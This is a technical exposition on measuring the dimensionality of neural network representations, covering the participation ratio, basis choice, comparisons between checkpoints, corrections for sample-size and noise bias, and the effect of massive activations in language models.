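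Another network, trained with moderate weight decay (a penalty on large weights), supports the same reading. It memorized only some of the wrong labels, and removing its high-IPR neurons raised its accuracy on the corrupted examples because the memorizing neurons then had more influence on the output. With stronger weight decay, low-IPR neurons almost disappeared, and the network gave the true answers to the examples with false labels.

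Without regularization, the low-IPR neurons also help cancel the leftover terms in the addition calculation. Removing them changes the loss but hardly affects accuracy on unseen pairs, because accuracy depends only on which output is largest.

A more serious gap is that the IPR uses only relative sizes within a weight vector, so it can miss changes in how strongly a neuron affects the output. Doshi and colleagues trained networks with and without batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's output and multiplies it by a learned factor. The two distributions of IPR were similar, with many low-IPR neurons in both. But the network with batch normalization had learned small factors for its low-IPR neurons, which largely silenced them. A researcher who tracks the IPR through training should also track each neuron's effect on the output.

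Doshi and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with some of the labels corrupted. Weight decay again led the network to ignore the false labels. But they did not sort its neurons by IPR, and they note that the features behind generalization are harder to quantify there. For digits, there is no formula for choosing a basis in which a generalizing neuron would stand out.

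### When no theory names the basis

A high IPR is informative only if the researcher chose the basis beforehand, or if one basis gives high values for many vectors at once. Searching for the basis that maximizes the IPR of a single vector reveals nothing about that vector, because any vector has an IPR of 1, the maximum possible value, in a basis whose first axis points along it.

The individual neurons of a hidden layer are a reasonable choice of basis when a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Applying ReLU along rotated axes would therefore change what the network computes.

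This also matters for the Fourier IPR, which depends on two choices of basis. It uses frequencies in place of tokens but keeps the original neurons. Suppose we replaced those neurons with equal mixtures of 48 neurons that each have a different frequency. Each mixture would spread over 96 coefficients and have an IPR of about 0.01, although the mixtures together would hold the same information as the original neurons. Gromov's network rules out such mixing by squaring each neuron's input, as ReLU does in other networks.

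In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and later layers read that vector through weight matrices. The stream has no built-in axes, because if it were rotated and the matrices adjusted to match, the model would compute the same function. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) over the stream's coordinates is therefore arbitrary in principle.

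Real models depart from this principle, as Oskin (2026) explains in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*. Normalization layers give each coordinate its own scale, and earlier work also traces a preference for particular axes to Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size for each coordinate. Oskin compared two rotations of the 768-dimensional stream in a small language model. One only reorders coordinates and flips some signs, and the other mixes all the coordinates. Adjusting each coordinate's scale and offset could undo the first rotation with a relative error of 0.05, but the second with an error of 0.34. The coordinates therefore differ from arbitrary directions, but a high IPR measured in them may come from the optimizer or the normalization rather than from what the model represents.

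After a random rotation, any vector of n entries has an expected IPR of 3/(n + 2), which serves as a simple baseline. If the IPR along the neurons' own axes is about the same, there is no sign that those axes are special for that vector. An IPR well above or well below the baseline signals structure. The cosine's IPR in the token basis, for example, is well below it.

A more drastic option is to choose the basis before training. Oskin drew a random basis and added a term to the loss that penalized correlations between its axes in the first half of a 12-layer model. In the seven of eight training runs that succeeded, the sum of squared correlations was 3 to 28 times smaller in the chosen basis than in comparison bases. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 19.1 to 19.5. The method does not help with studying an existing model, but the result suggests that the basis in these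 layers is partly an accident of training.

### Changes that leave every eigenvalue in place

The PR avoids all these choices, but avoiding them has a drawback, which a layer of two units can illustrate. Let a and b be two unrelated properties of the input, such as an object's colour and size, each with variance 1 over the test inputs. At an early checkpoint, the first unit carries 2a and the second carries b. The units are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1, so the PR is 5² / (16 + 1) = 1.47.

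Training then weakens the first property, colour, and strengthens the second, size, until the units carry a and 2b. Their variances are now 1 and 4. The covariance matrix has the same two eigenvalues in the opposite order, so the PR is still 1.47, even though size now accounts for 80% of the variance and colour used to. Any other measure computed from the eigenvalues alone, such as the effective rank or the stable rank, also stays the same.

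Post-training, the stage that teaches a pretrained language model to follow instructions or to reason, can leave the relative sizes of the singular values in the model's weight matrices almost unchanged. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) examined 12 sequences of post-training on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It compared the singular values of each weight matrix before and after every step using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional. The similarity exceeded 0.9999 every time, although behaviour often changed a great deal. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest singular values and could hide changes among the small ones, but the paper also reports that post-training usually preserved the stable rank.

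To find out which part of the weight change ΔW matters, we can write it in the coordinates of the original matrix W₀. With W₀ = UΣVᵀ, the change becomes UᵀΔWV. The diagonal entries strengthen or weaken existing links between input and output directions, and to a first approximation only they alter the singular values. The off-diagonal entries connect input directions to different output directions. The rest of the change lies outside the directions that the original matrix used.

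Qi and colleagues removed the diagonal part and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had improved the average score by at least one point, the altered model stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained one. The exception, a small model trained to imitate a far larger one, lost 20.3 points and often produced long loops of second-guessing without giving an answer. So the singular values can matter, but in most of these cases nearly all of the improvement came from changes of direction.

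He and Cao (2025) found in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* that post-training multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor and rotated the input and output directions together. The effective rank, the stable rank and the PR depend only on the relative sizes of the singular values, so they would miss both changes. A comparison model with the same architecture but different pretraining data showed neither pattern.

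Both studies concern weights. The PR of activations could still change after post-training, because activations also depend on the inputs and on how successive layers fit together. Even so, the studies show that a model's behaviour can change greatly with almost no change in the weight spectrum.

### Comparing two checkpoints directly

To detect a rotation, a researcher has to compare two sets of activations directly instead of first reducing each set to a number. Three methods do this.

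Subspace angles, which Rajan and colleagues used, compare the leading directions at the two checkpoints. Every angle is 90 degrees if the new directions are perpendicular to all the old ones. The researcher must decide how many directions to include, and the angles don't reflect how much variance each direction carries.

The Bures distance compares the full covariance matrices, so it takes account of both directions and variances. First divide each matrix by its total variance, which gives ρ and σ. Then

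d = √(2 − 2F), where F is the trace of (√ρ σ √ρ)^(1/2).

The distance is 0 for identical matrices and √2, about 1.41, for activity in completely separate directions.

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment compares the activations at the two checkpoints input by input. Let X and Y be the centred activations at the first and second checkpoints, with matching rows for each input. The method finds the rotation R (reflections are allowed) that brings XR as close as possible to Y. If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. The quality of the fit shows how much of the change was a rotation, and R shows how far the activity turned.

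The layer with two units shows why it helps to have the activations and not just their covariance. Suppose two networks again start from (2a, b). The properties swap strengths in one network, giving (a, 2b), and swap units in the other, giving (b, 2a).

| Change from (2a, b) | To (a, 2b) | To (b, 2a) |
|---|---|---|
| PR before and after | 1.47, 1.47 | 1.47, 1.47 |
| Angle between leading directions | 90° | 90° |
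| Bures distance | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Share of variance that the best rotation explains | 60% | 100% |

Only Procrustes alignment distinguishes the two cases. In the second network, colour is still the dominant property but has moved to the other unit, so the next layer could still read it if two weights were swapped. In the first network, no rotation of the old activations reproduces the new ones. If the two properties had equal variance and traded places, the covariance matrix would not change and the Bures distance would be zero.

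### Rotations inside a language model

Oskin used Procrustes alignment to compare each layer of a trained network with the next, instead of one checkpoint with another. The models had 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and the results are averages over the five of nine training runs that produced a usable model. The directions that represent concepts turned by about 29 degrees from layer to layer. A single rotation, fitted to general activations and not to the concepts, predicted their new positions with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming no movement. Such a rotation does not change the PR, whatever its size.

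In the last few layers, however, a rotation captured only 38% of the change, and the vectors grew 1.74 times longer, which no rotation can cause. Oskin concludes that the model adds its answer as new content rather than rotating existing content towards the output. To check the method, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the alignment recovered it perfectly.

The axes also differ between training runs. Oskin matched pairs of models by their output directions and found their concept directions 89.7 degrees apart on average. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so that angle means little without reference values, which were 91.4 degrees for random orientations and about 20 degrees for repeated measurements of a single model. Mehendale and Chopra found that small networks trained on modular addition used different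 Fourier coordinates in different runs, but their hidden representations matched after a rotation. These representations did not match those of networks trained on another task or on random labels.

These results favour the PR for comparing separate training runs, since a measure that depended on the axes would mostly reflect accidents of initialization. The PR can also detect changes that ordinary tests miss. Oskin trained models with an added penalty that pulled every layer's activity towards the output directions. The PR in the early and middle layers fell from about 25 to 14, while perplexity was 19.5, compared with 19.2 without the penalty.

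### The length of the path through training

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss most of the movement between them. In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, Krishnagopal (2026) adds up the Bures distances between successive checkpoints to get a path length. Dividing this length by the direct distance between the first and last checkpoints gives the tortuosity, which is 1 for a direct route and larger for a roundabout one.

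In one experiment, small networks received ten random numbers and had to predict whether the count of positive numbers among the first k was odd or even. The task gets harder as k grows because the network must combine more inputs. After 300 training updates, the averages over ten runs were as follows.

| k | Path length | Direct distance | Tortuosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
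| 2 | 3.05 | 1.06 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 1.03 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 4.59 | 0.89 | 5.14 |

The hardest task produced the smallest change between the network's endpoints, but its path was almost three times as long as the easiest task's. Tortuosity also increased with k in image networks. In one that had to combine photographs of animals and vehicles, the average rose from 1.54 to 8.13 as k went from 1 to 3.

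Krishnagopal also compared networks trained on the same task, using a separate set of 30 runs per task. Networks with higher tortuosity, meaning they had taken more roundabout routes, changed more during 30 further passes through the data and were more sensitive to small random changes in their weights. The direct distance did not predict either outcome.

Applying the same rotation to every checkpoint leaves the length of the Bures path unchanged, as Krishnagopal confirmed, so the overall choice of axes does not matter. A rotation between checkpoints adds to the length unless it leaves the covariance matrix the same. Together, these properties make the path useful for detecting hidden reorganization, but its length also includes rotations that later layers undo, which have no effect on what the network computes.

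Path length also depends on how often the researcher saves checkpoints. In a related task with k = 4, keeping only every twentieth checkpoint lowered the tortuosity from 2.05 to 1.71, though the ordering of the tasks stayed the same. Values are therefore comparable only between runs with the same spacing, and small back-and-forth movements can lengthen a path without any lasting reorganization. A Procrustes fit between checkpoints on either side of a suspected change can help distinguish a mere rotation from new content, provided there are many more inputs than dimensions. With only a few inputs, some rotation will fit almost any pair of checkpoints.

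## How sample size and noise bias the estimate

A participation ratio (PR) computed from recorded activity depends on how many inputs the researcher used, even if the network never changes. After mean subtraction, P inputs span at most P − 1 directions, and the measured PR underestimates the true one even when it is well below that limit. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* gives an example from mouse visual cortex, using recordings of about 10,000 neurons first reported in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019). The linear dimension of the responses was around 30 when the mice saw 32 images and around 1,000 when they saw 2,800. The lower figure mostly reflects the size of the experiment, since 32 images allow at most 31 dimensions.

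Chun, Canatar, Chung and Lee work out the size of this bias, and a way to remove most of it, in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, a September 2025 preprint that became a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR. For P inputs and Q neurons, their approximation is

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true),

where the true PR is the value that unlimited inputs and unlimited neurons would give. Suppose the true PR is 50 and a researcher records 100 neurons during 200 inputs. The right-hand side is 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035, so the measured PR is about 29. The smallest of the three numbers has the most influence, as with electrical resistors in parallel.

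The approximation assumes that P, Q and the true PR are all large, that every input evokes a response of about the same overall strength, and that every neuron is about equally responsive. If some inputs evoke stronger responses than others, P shrinks to an effective number of inputs, which is the participation ratio of the activation vectors' squared lengths. For example, if a tenth of 200 inputs evoke activation vectors with six times the squared length of the rest, the effective number of inputs is only 100.

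In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit in a layer, which removes the 1/Q term if the question is about that layer. The term returns if the researcher treats the layer as a sample from an imaginary, infinitely wide network, which is one way to compare networks of different widths.

### Inputs paired with themselves

The bias comes from coincidences in a sum. When activations are measured from their average, the PR can be written as

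PR = (average squared length)² / (average squared dot product of two inputs).

The dot product of two activation vectors is large when they point in similar directions and zero when they are perpendicular. The formula for the true PR uses two inputs chosen independently from an unlimited supply, so they almost never coincide. The usual calculation on a finite sample, however, also pairs each input with itself.

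Suppose every activation vector has length 1 and the true PR is 200. Two different inputs then have an average squared dot product of 1/200, or 0.005, while an input paired with itself has a squared dot product of 1. With 200 inputs there are 40,000 ordered pairs. The squared dot products add up to 199 for the 39,800 pairs of different inputs and to 200 for the 200 self-pairs. The average over all pairs is 399/40,000, or just under 0.01, which gives a PR of about 100. The self-pairs are only 0.5% of the pairs, but including them halves the estimate. Without them, the average is 199/39,800, or 0.005, which gives the true PR of 200.

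The same bias arises with neurons, because each squared dot product is a sum over pairs of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself. The numerator has a smaller bias of the same kind when the lengths vary.

The corrected estimator averages only over distinct inputs and distinct neurons. Because the mean is computed from the same inputs, subtracting it creates terms that involve four inputs at once, so the method needs at least four inputs. A program can compute the full sums and subtract the terms where indices coincide, which is faster than adding up the distinct combinations one by one. The computing time then grows with the size of the data at the same rate as for the ordinary PR. A researcher who has recorded every neuron can correct for the sampling of inputs alone.

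Both corrected averages are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many samples. Their ratio still has a small bias, because dividing by an uncertain number distorts the average. Suppose a denominator should be 1 but comes out as 0.8 or 1.2 equally often. Its average is correct, but its reciprocal is 1.25 or 0.83, which averages 1.04. Chun, Canatar and colleagues calculate that the remaining bias grows in proportion to the true PR, whereas the bias that the correction removes grows roughly with the square of the true PR. In some symmetric cases, the leading term of the remaining bias is zero.

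The correction assumes that inputs are drawn independently, so 10,000 tokens from 50 documents do not count as 10,000 inputs. Tokens from the same document tend to have similar activations, so pairing them causes a milder version of the self-pair problem. Averaging only over pairs from different documents would avoid this.

If the sample includes every input of interest, the PR needs no sample-size correction. In modular addition with p = 113, a researcher can compute the exact PR by running all 12,769 input pairs through the network. For a random subset of a finite set, the paper gives a separate version of the estimator that uses the size of the full set.

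### What this does to a training curve

The bias depends on the true PR, so unlike a constant bias, it can distort the changes a researcher measures in a network. The table shows what the approximation predicts when the researcher records every unit in a layer.

| True PR | 200 inputs | 400 inputs | 2,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 44 | 49 |
| 100 | 67 | 80 | 95 |
| 200 | 100 | 133 | 182 |
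| 500 | 143 | 222 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 286 | 667 |

Some studies of language models use 200 inputs per task. With that many inputs, a fall in the true PR from 200 to 100 appears as a fall from 100 to 67, a drop of only a third. A true fall from 1,000 to 500 appears as a fall from 167 to 143, a drop of 14% that could be mistaken for random variation. For small changes, the measured percentage change is the true one multiplied by the ratio of measured to true PR.

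Changing the number of inputs between checkpoints is worse, because it can create a false trend. If a researcher uses 200 inputs at one checkpoint and 400 at the next, a true PR that stays at 200 will be measured as 100 and then 133. The same switch would hide a fall in the true PR from 200 to 133, because both measurements would be 100.

If the researcher keeps the inputs fixed, the measured PR usually moves in the right direction and at the right time, but by too little. An exception is when training makes the responses more uneven in strength. Suppose the true PR stays at 200, but a tenth of the 200 inputs begin to evoke responses with six times the squared length of the others, and the direction of each response is unrelated to its strength. The effective number of inputs falls to 100, and the measured PR falls from 100 to 67. On a plot, this looks the same as the halving in the previous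 example.

Readers can roughly correct the bias in published values by subtracting 1/P from 1/PR(measured) and inverting the result. For example, a reported PR of 67 from 200 inputs becomes about 100. This works poorly when the reported value is close to P, because a small measurement error can change the estimate by thousands. With 200 inputs, a measured PR of 190 gives a corrected PR of 3,800, while 195 gives 7,800. When the true PR is far below P, little correction is needed. With the same 200 inputs, a true PR of 10 is measured as about 9.5.

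### Noise raises the estimate

Independent noise raises the PR because it adds variance in every direction. A layer of 768 units whose activity varies along 20 directions, each with variance 1, has a PR of 20. If noise adds a variance of 0.01 along each of the 768 directions, the PR rises to 37. A noisy estimate from few inputs may therefore look about right, because the upward bias from noise can offset the downward bias from the small sample.

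Noise still inflates the estimate after the self-pairs are removed. If each activation has its own independent error, the errors average out of the corrected denominator, which multiplies only different measurements together, but they remain in the numerator, which contains squares of single measurements. Noise with a tenth of the signal's variance would multiply the estimate corrected for both inputs and neurons by 1.1², or 1.21.

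Chun, Canatar and colleagues solve this by recording the response to every input twice. Wherever the formula squares an activation, they multiply its value in one trial by its value in the other. If the signal is s and the errors are e₁ and e₂, the product (s + e₁)(s + e₂) averages to s², because the errors are independent and average zero. Squaring a single measurement would give s² plus the variance of the noise. The method needs only two trials and also handles noise that scales with the signal. Averaging repeated recordings before computing the PR reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it.

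Noise that persists from one trial to the next, such as a slow drift in the recording, remains in the estimate. The paper proposes averaging over all pairs among N trials, which it says reduces this error by a factor of N. That can work if only neighbouring trials share the noise, but if every pair shares it equally, averaging does not reduce the error.

A trained network with its random components switched off gives the same activations every time, but noise can still enter through the way a researcher summarizes them. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which studies transformers, each token's vector is an average over a limited number of contexts in which the token appeared, so the average contains some error. This error pulls the PR up towards the width of the layer. It is larger in better models, because their representation of a token changes more with context. The variance behind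 the error differed by a factor of 700 across the paper's training runs. A rise in the PR during training could therefore come from growing sensitivity to context rather than from a richer set of token representations. The paper's remedy, which resembles the two-trial method, is to split the contexts into two halves, average each half separately, and compute the PR from the covariance between the halves.

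### Tests on simulated, brain and language model data

Chun, Canatar and colleagues tested the corrected estimate on simulated data with a true PR of 50. They varied the number of inputs with 100 neurons, and then the number of neurons with 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of both, with a slight bias only in very small samples, while the uncorrected PR was far too low. Correcting for inputs alone or neurons alone removed only part of the error. The test is good evidence that the correction works for small samples, but weaker evidence that it works for noisy data, because the stated settings imply that noise made up only about 0.4% of the total variance.

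The four brain datasets all recorded responses to natural images:

- calcium imaging of the primary visual cortex in mice,
- electrode recordings of local electrical activity in macaque area V4,
- electrode recordings of individual neurons in macaque inferotemporal (IT) cortex,
- functional MRI of human IT cortex.

The true PR of these brain areas is unknown, so the paper tested whether an estimate from part of a dataset matched the estimate from all of it. The fully corrected version changed least as the number of images or recording units varied. Stability is necessary for accuracy but does not guarantee it. If electrodes record certain kinds of neuron more often than others, for example, every subsample will have the same bias and the estimates will all be close to the same wrong value. The paper offers a weighted version for such cases, but using it requires knowing how the sample differs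 from the intended population.

For the language model test, the researchers fed the base version of Llama 3 sentences from FLORES+, a translation dataset, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They recorded the 4,096 activations at the last token of each sentence. Since they had every unit in the layer, correcting for the number of neurons sampled made almost no difference. Correcting for the number of inputs made the estimate nearly independent of how many sentences they used.

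They also compared layers using a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. The uncorrected PR was much too low in every layer but kept the overall profile, rising towards the middle of the model and then falling. The corrected PR showed finer differences between layers that the uncorrected PR missed. The harmonic approximation explains both results. With 48 inputs, true values of 60 and 120 would be estimated as about 27 and 34, which keeps their order but removes most of the difference. This suggests that an uncorrected PR can show a large rise or fall during training but may miss a smaller reorganization.

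### Correcting the local version

Sample size matters even more when the PR is computed within small neighbourhoods, because each contains few points. Recanatesi and colleagues used this local PR to bring the measure closer to intrinsic dimension. Chun, Canatar and colleagues instead apply the corrected estimator to each neighbourhood. They measure distance relative to the local spread of the data, which favours neighbours along the surface over those that noise has pushed off it.

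On simulated curved data with noise, the corrected local PR approached the true intrinsic dimension as the neighbourhoods shrank to the minimum of four points. The uncorrected local PR was too low, and the TwoNN nearest-neighbour estimate was much too high. But the corrected method had an advantage over TwoNN because it could use a second noisy trial to cancel the noise. In recordings from a macaque's primary visual cortex, the corrected local PR was also far below the TwoNN estimate, but the true dimension of those data is unknown. The local method is slower than TwoNN because it calculates all pairwise distances and repeats the estimate for each neighbourhood size.

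### Earlier corrections

Kong and Valiant had already used distinct inputs in 2017 to estimate the spectral moments of a covariance matrix, which are the sums of its eigenvalues raised to successive powers. The PR is computed from only the first two. Kong and Valiant assumed that the researcher observes every feature. *Estimating the Spectral Moments of the Kernel Integral Operator* (Chun, Chung and Lee, 2024) showed that the estimates remain biased if the features are also a sample, and extended the method to use distinct inputs and distinct features together.

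Neuroscientists had concentrated on noise. The 2019 mouse study introduced cross-validated principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in one set of responses and then measures how much of the variance along them reappears in a repeated set. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) showed that this method is biased because noise tilts the directions away from those of the signal. Pospisil and Pillow's method estimates the moments from two repeats and then fits a curve to the eigenvalue spectrum.

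The mouse study had concluded that the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k. Pospisil and Pillow found that the spectrum instead falls slowly over about the first ten directions and more steeply after that. This correction raised the PR to 1.68 times the value implied by the 1/k spectrum, but reduced the number of directions needed to explain 75% of the variance from 902 to 357. Whether the activity looks higher- or lower-dimensional after the correction therefore depends on the measure.

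Chun, Canatar and colleagues criticize earlier corrections, including Pospisil and Pillow's, for relying on strong assumptions and ignoring the sampling of neurons. The criticism about assumptions applies more to the fitted curve than to the moment estimates, which Pospisil and Pillow prove are unbiased for any distribution with finite moments. Ignoring the sampling of neurons does not matter when every neuron in an artificial layer is recorded.

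Correcting the PR does not correct the eigenvalue spectrum it is computed from. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) points out that moment-based methods can adjust a single number without showing how sampling has changed the individual eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

### Effective rank lacks a comparable correction

The effective rank seems to have no equally simple, nearly unbiased estimator. The PR is a ratio of two sums of products of activations, and a researcher can average such products over distinct inputs. The effective rank depends on logarithms of the individual eigenvalues, so no finite set of such averages yields it directly.

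The eigenvalue version of the effective rank usually underestimates the true value because small samples exaggerate the differences among eigenvalues. The largest come out too large and the smallest too small, as *Eigenvectors of some large sample covariance matrix ensembles* (2009) explains. *The Vendi Score* (2022), which proposes an exponential-entropy measure of dataset diversity, notes that the entropy of a sample is on average no greater than the true entropy. Gupta (2026), in *The Geometry of Saturation*, derives a bias that is inversely proportional to the number of samples but depends on the entire spectrum, which the researcher does not know.

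How the two measures compare depends on the spectrum. For r equal eigenvalues and K samples, Gupta's formula puts the bias at −(r² − 1)/(2K). With 100 equal directions and 1,000 samples, the effective rank would read about 95, while the harmonic approximation gives a PR of 91. (Gupta's paper also wrongly claims that any invertible linear change of the features leaves the effective rank unchanged, but a direct calculation for Gaussian data confirms the figure of 95.)

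The comparison reverses when the spectrum has a long tail. For the earlier spectrum of 1,000 eigenvalues (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), a hundred inputs are enough to estimate the PR, about 2.5, reasonably well. They are too few to estimate the effective rank computed from the singular values, about 180, because they span at most 99 directions after mean subtraction.

Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, compared the two orders of entropy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between images, without subtracting the mean. With a similarity measure that allows infinitely many dimensions, the order-1 count (the exponential entropy) was still growing quickly at 20,000 images, while the order-2 count (the PR of the same eigenvalues) had nearly settled before 10,000. They proved that the error of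 the order-2 count shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, whatever the similarity measure. With ordinary 768-dimensional features, the order-1 count had almost settled at 5,000 images. If the number of inputs needed grows in proportion to the width, a 4,096-dimensional layer would need about 27,000.

Researchers can partly address the bias in the effective rank in two ways. Ospanov and Farnia keep only the t largest eigenvalues and divide the sum of the rest equally among them. The number of samples needed for a stable estimate is then proportional to t, but this measures a different quantity from the original effective rank. Researchers can also estimate the true eigenvalues, with a method such as that in *Spectrum Estimation* (2014), and compute the effective rank from those. This may reduce the bias, but any errors in the estimated eigenvalues carry over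 to the result. The safest way to track the effective rank is to keep the inputs fixed and check that the trend remains when the number of inputs is doubled.

### Intervals without duplicates

Even an unbiased estimate varies from sample to sample, so a reported change in the PR needs a confidence interval. The standard method is the bootstrap, which draws P inputs with replacement from the original P, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. For the PR, the bootstrap produces intervals that are too low.

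The duplicates cause the problem, because a copy of an input acts like another self-pair. In a resample of size P, any two positions have a 1 in P chance of holding the same input, which roughly doubles the number of self-pairs. For the uncorrected PR, the approximation becomes

1/PR(resampled) ≈ 2/P + 1/PR(true).

With 200 inputs and a true PR of 200, the original sample gives an estimate of about 100, but the estimates from resamples centre on 67. An interval made from the middle 95% of these could easily exclude both the original estimate and the true value. If the corrected estimator treats copies of an input as different inputs, its estimates from resamples would centre on about 100 instead of 200. One solution is to track which input each copy came from and leave out pairs that come from the same input.

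Drawing smaller subsamples without replacement avoids duplicates. Chun, Canatar and colleagues did this for Llama 3, and their error bars show the standard deviation over 50 random draws. Those bars describe variation at the smaller sample size and are not intervals for the full dataset. As the subsamples approach the size of the full dataset, they overlap more and the bars shrink to zero, even though uncertainty about new sentences remains.

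Half-samples are convenient because, for estimates that behave roughly like averages, the standard deviation over random halves of the data is about equal to the standard error of the full estimate. With 90% subsamples it is about a third of the standard error, and with 10% subsamples it is about three times as large. The researcher should use the corrected PR for this, since the uncorrected one would be lower in the halves than in the full sample.

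To compute confidence intervals, Pospisil and Pillow avoid duplicates another way, by simulating new datasets from a model fitted to the original recordings and repeating the analysis on each one. This keeps the sample size the same, but the accuracy of the intervals depends on how accurate the model is.

To compare two checkpoints, the researcher should run the same half of the inputs through both, compute the change in the PR, and repeat this with other halves. Much of the variation from the choice of inputs then cancels, so the interval for the change can be narrower than the intervals for the separate values would suggest. This interval reflects only the choice of inputs, so testing whether the change would occur in another training run requires retraining the network from a different random start.

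## How outlier activations and rescaling change the estimate

Even with plenty of inputs and no noise, a single coordinate can determine the participation ratio (PR) of a language model's layer. A few entries of the residual stream, the running vector that the layers read and add to, are often hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers call these entries massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a 2024 definition under which an activation is massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median. Smaller models have the same pattern at lower values. Massive activations appear in the same few coordinates whatever the text, mostly at the first token or delimiters.

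Massive activations usually accompany attention sinks, which are tokens that receive most of a head's attention despite having little content. Sinks arise because the weights that a head assigns to the tokens it can see must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant, most of the weight goes to a sink, typically the first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks that add extreme values to the residual stream. Later blocks add far smaller amounts, so the values persist until a few late blocks cancel them with values of the opposite sign. This alone can make the PR of the raw residual stream fall and rise again with depth.

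### How one coordinate caps the PR

The denominator of the PR is the sum of the covariance matrix's squared entries, which include the squared variance of the outlier coordinate. If that coordinate has a share s of the total variance, the denominator is at least s² times the numerator, so

PR ≤ 1 / s².

If one coordinate has 59% of the variance, the participation ratio is at most 1/0.59², or about 2.9. This limit is the same for 1,000 coordinates as for 10,000, because the formula does not include the layer's width.

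Measures that give less weight to large shares of the variance are less affected by outliers. If one direction has 59% of the variance and 1,000 others divide the rest equally, the stable rank is 1.7 and the PR is 2.9, but the exponential entropy of the eigenvalues is 33 and the effective rank, which uses singular values, is about 909.

In the same example, halving the size of the outlier's fluctuations would raise the PR from 2.9 to 14, even if the other 1,000 directions did not change. Such changes are likely during training. McClendon and colleagues found that massive activations grow and then level off or shrink, and that they peak earlier when weight decay is stronger. The ratio of the largest activation to the median can keep rising after the peak, because the median falls faster. A raw PR curve could therefore bend at a step that depends on an optimizer setting rather than on what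 the model has learned.

### Raw and standardized values in three models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the effect in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, while studying how language models come to refuse harmful requests. The remedy was to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation in a matched sample without sink tokens.

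| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance | Cap on PR | Raw PR | Standardized PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 2.9 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 9.8 | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | about 5,100 | 43 | 94 |

Qwen's raw PR is well below its cap, so the single outlier coordinate cannot fully explain it. If that coordinate were uncorrelated with the others, the PR would be at least 1/(0.59² + 0.41²), or 1.9, even if the other 41% of the variance lay along one direction. A PR that rounds to 1.0 requires a leading direction with at least 95% of the variance. The largest coordinate can contribute only 59 percentage points of that, so at least 36 must come from other coordinates that move in proportion to it.

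The likely reason, based on the findings of Sun and colleagues, is that the feed-forward blocks that create massive activations respond to one shared direction in their input. The outlier coordinates therefore spike together at almost fixed ratios, so their activity lies close to a line. Llama has at least three such coordinates, numbers 788, 1384 and 4062, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026). Number 788 is the one that accounts for 32% of the variance in Reblitz-Richardson's sample.

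Standardizing more than doubled OLMo's PR, even though OLMo has no comparable outlier. Standardizing removes ordinary differences in variance between coordinates as well as extreme ones, so the rise in PR does not measure how much outliers had distorted the raw value.

### What counts as a low value

Reblitz-Richardson compares each PR with two references. The first is the sample-rank ceiling, which is the number of inputs minus one and the limit set by the sample size. The second, the column-shuffle reference, is the PR after each column of the activation table is shuffled separately, where each row is a text and each column is a coordinate. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's variance but removes the correlations between coordinates, so this reference is the PR that the variances alone would give.

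The shuffle helps distinguish a low PR caused by an outlier coordinate from one caused by correlations among coordinates. An outlier keeps its share of the variance after shuffling, so the cap applies to the reference too. With an outlier that holds 59% of the variance, the reference is at most about 2.9, and a raw PR of 1.0 is at least a third of it. If a PR is only a few percent of its reference, correlations must be the cause.

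Reblitz-Richardson found low PRs at the control token that ends the prompt, where the study looks for the decision to refuse. The raw PR there was 14.7 for OLMo, 8.6 for Qwen, 10.3 for Llama and 9.4 for GPT-OSS-20B, or 4% to 8% of the shuffle references. Standardizing raised these values only to between 12.8 and 20.3. In OLMo, the largest coordinate had just 0.2% of the variance at this token. In the three models measured at both places, tokens from the request itself gave PRs 2.6 to 9.4 times as high.

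A single model can have a narrow spectrum at one token position and a broad one at another, and an outlier at one position need not affect the other. Part of the difference may arise simply because every prompt ends with the same control token, so the final position lacks the variance that differences between words add elsewhere.

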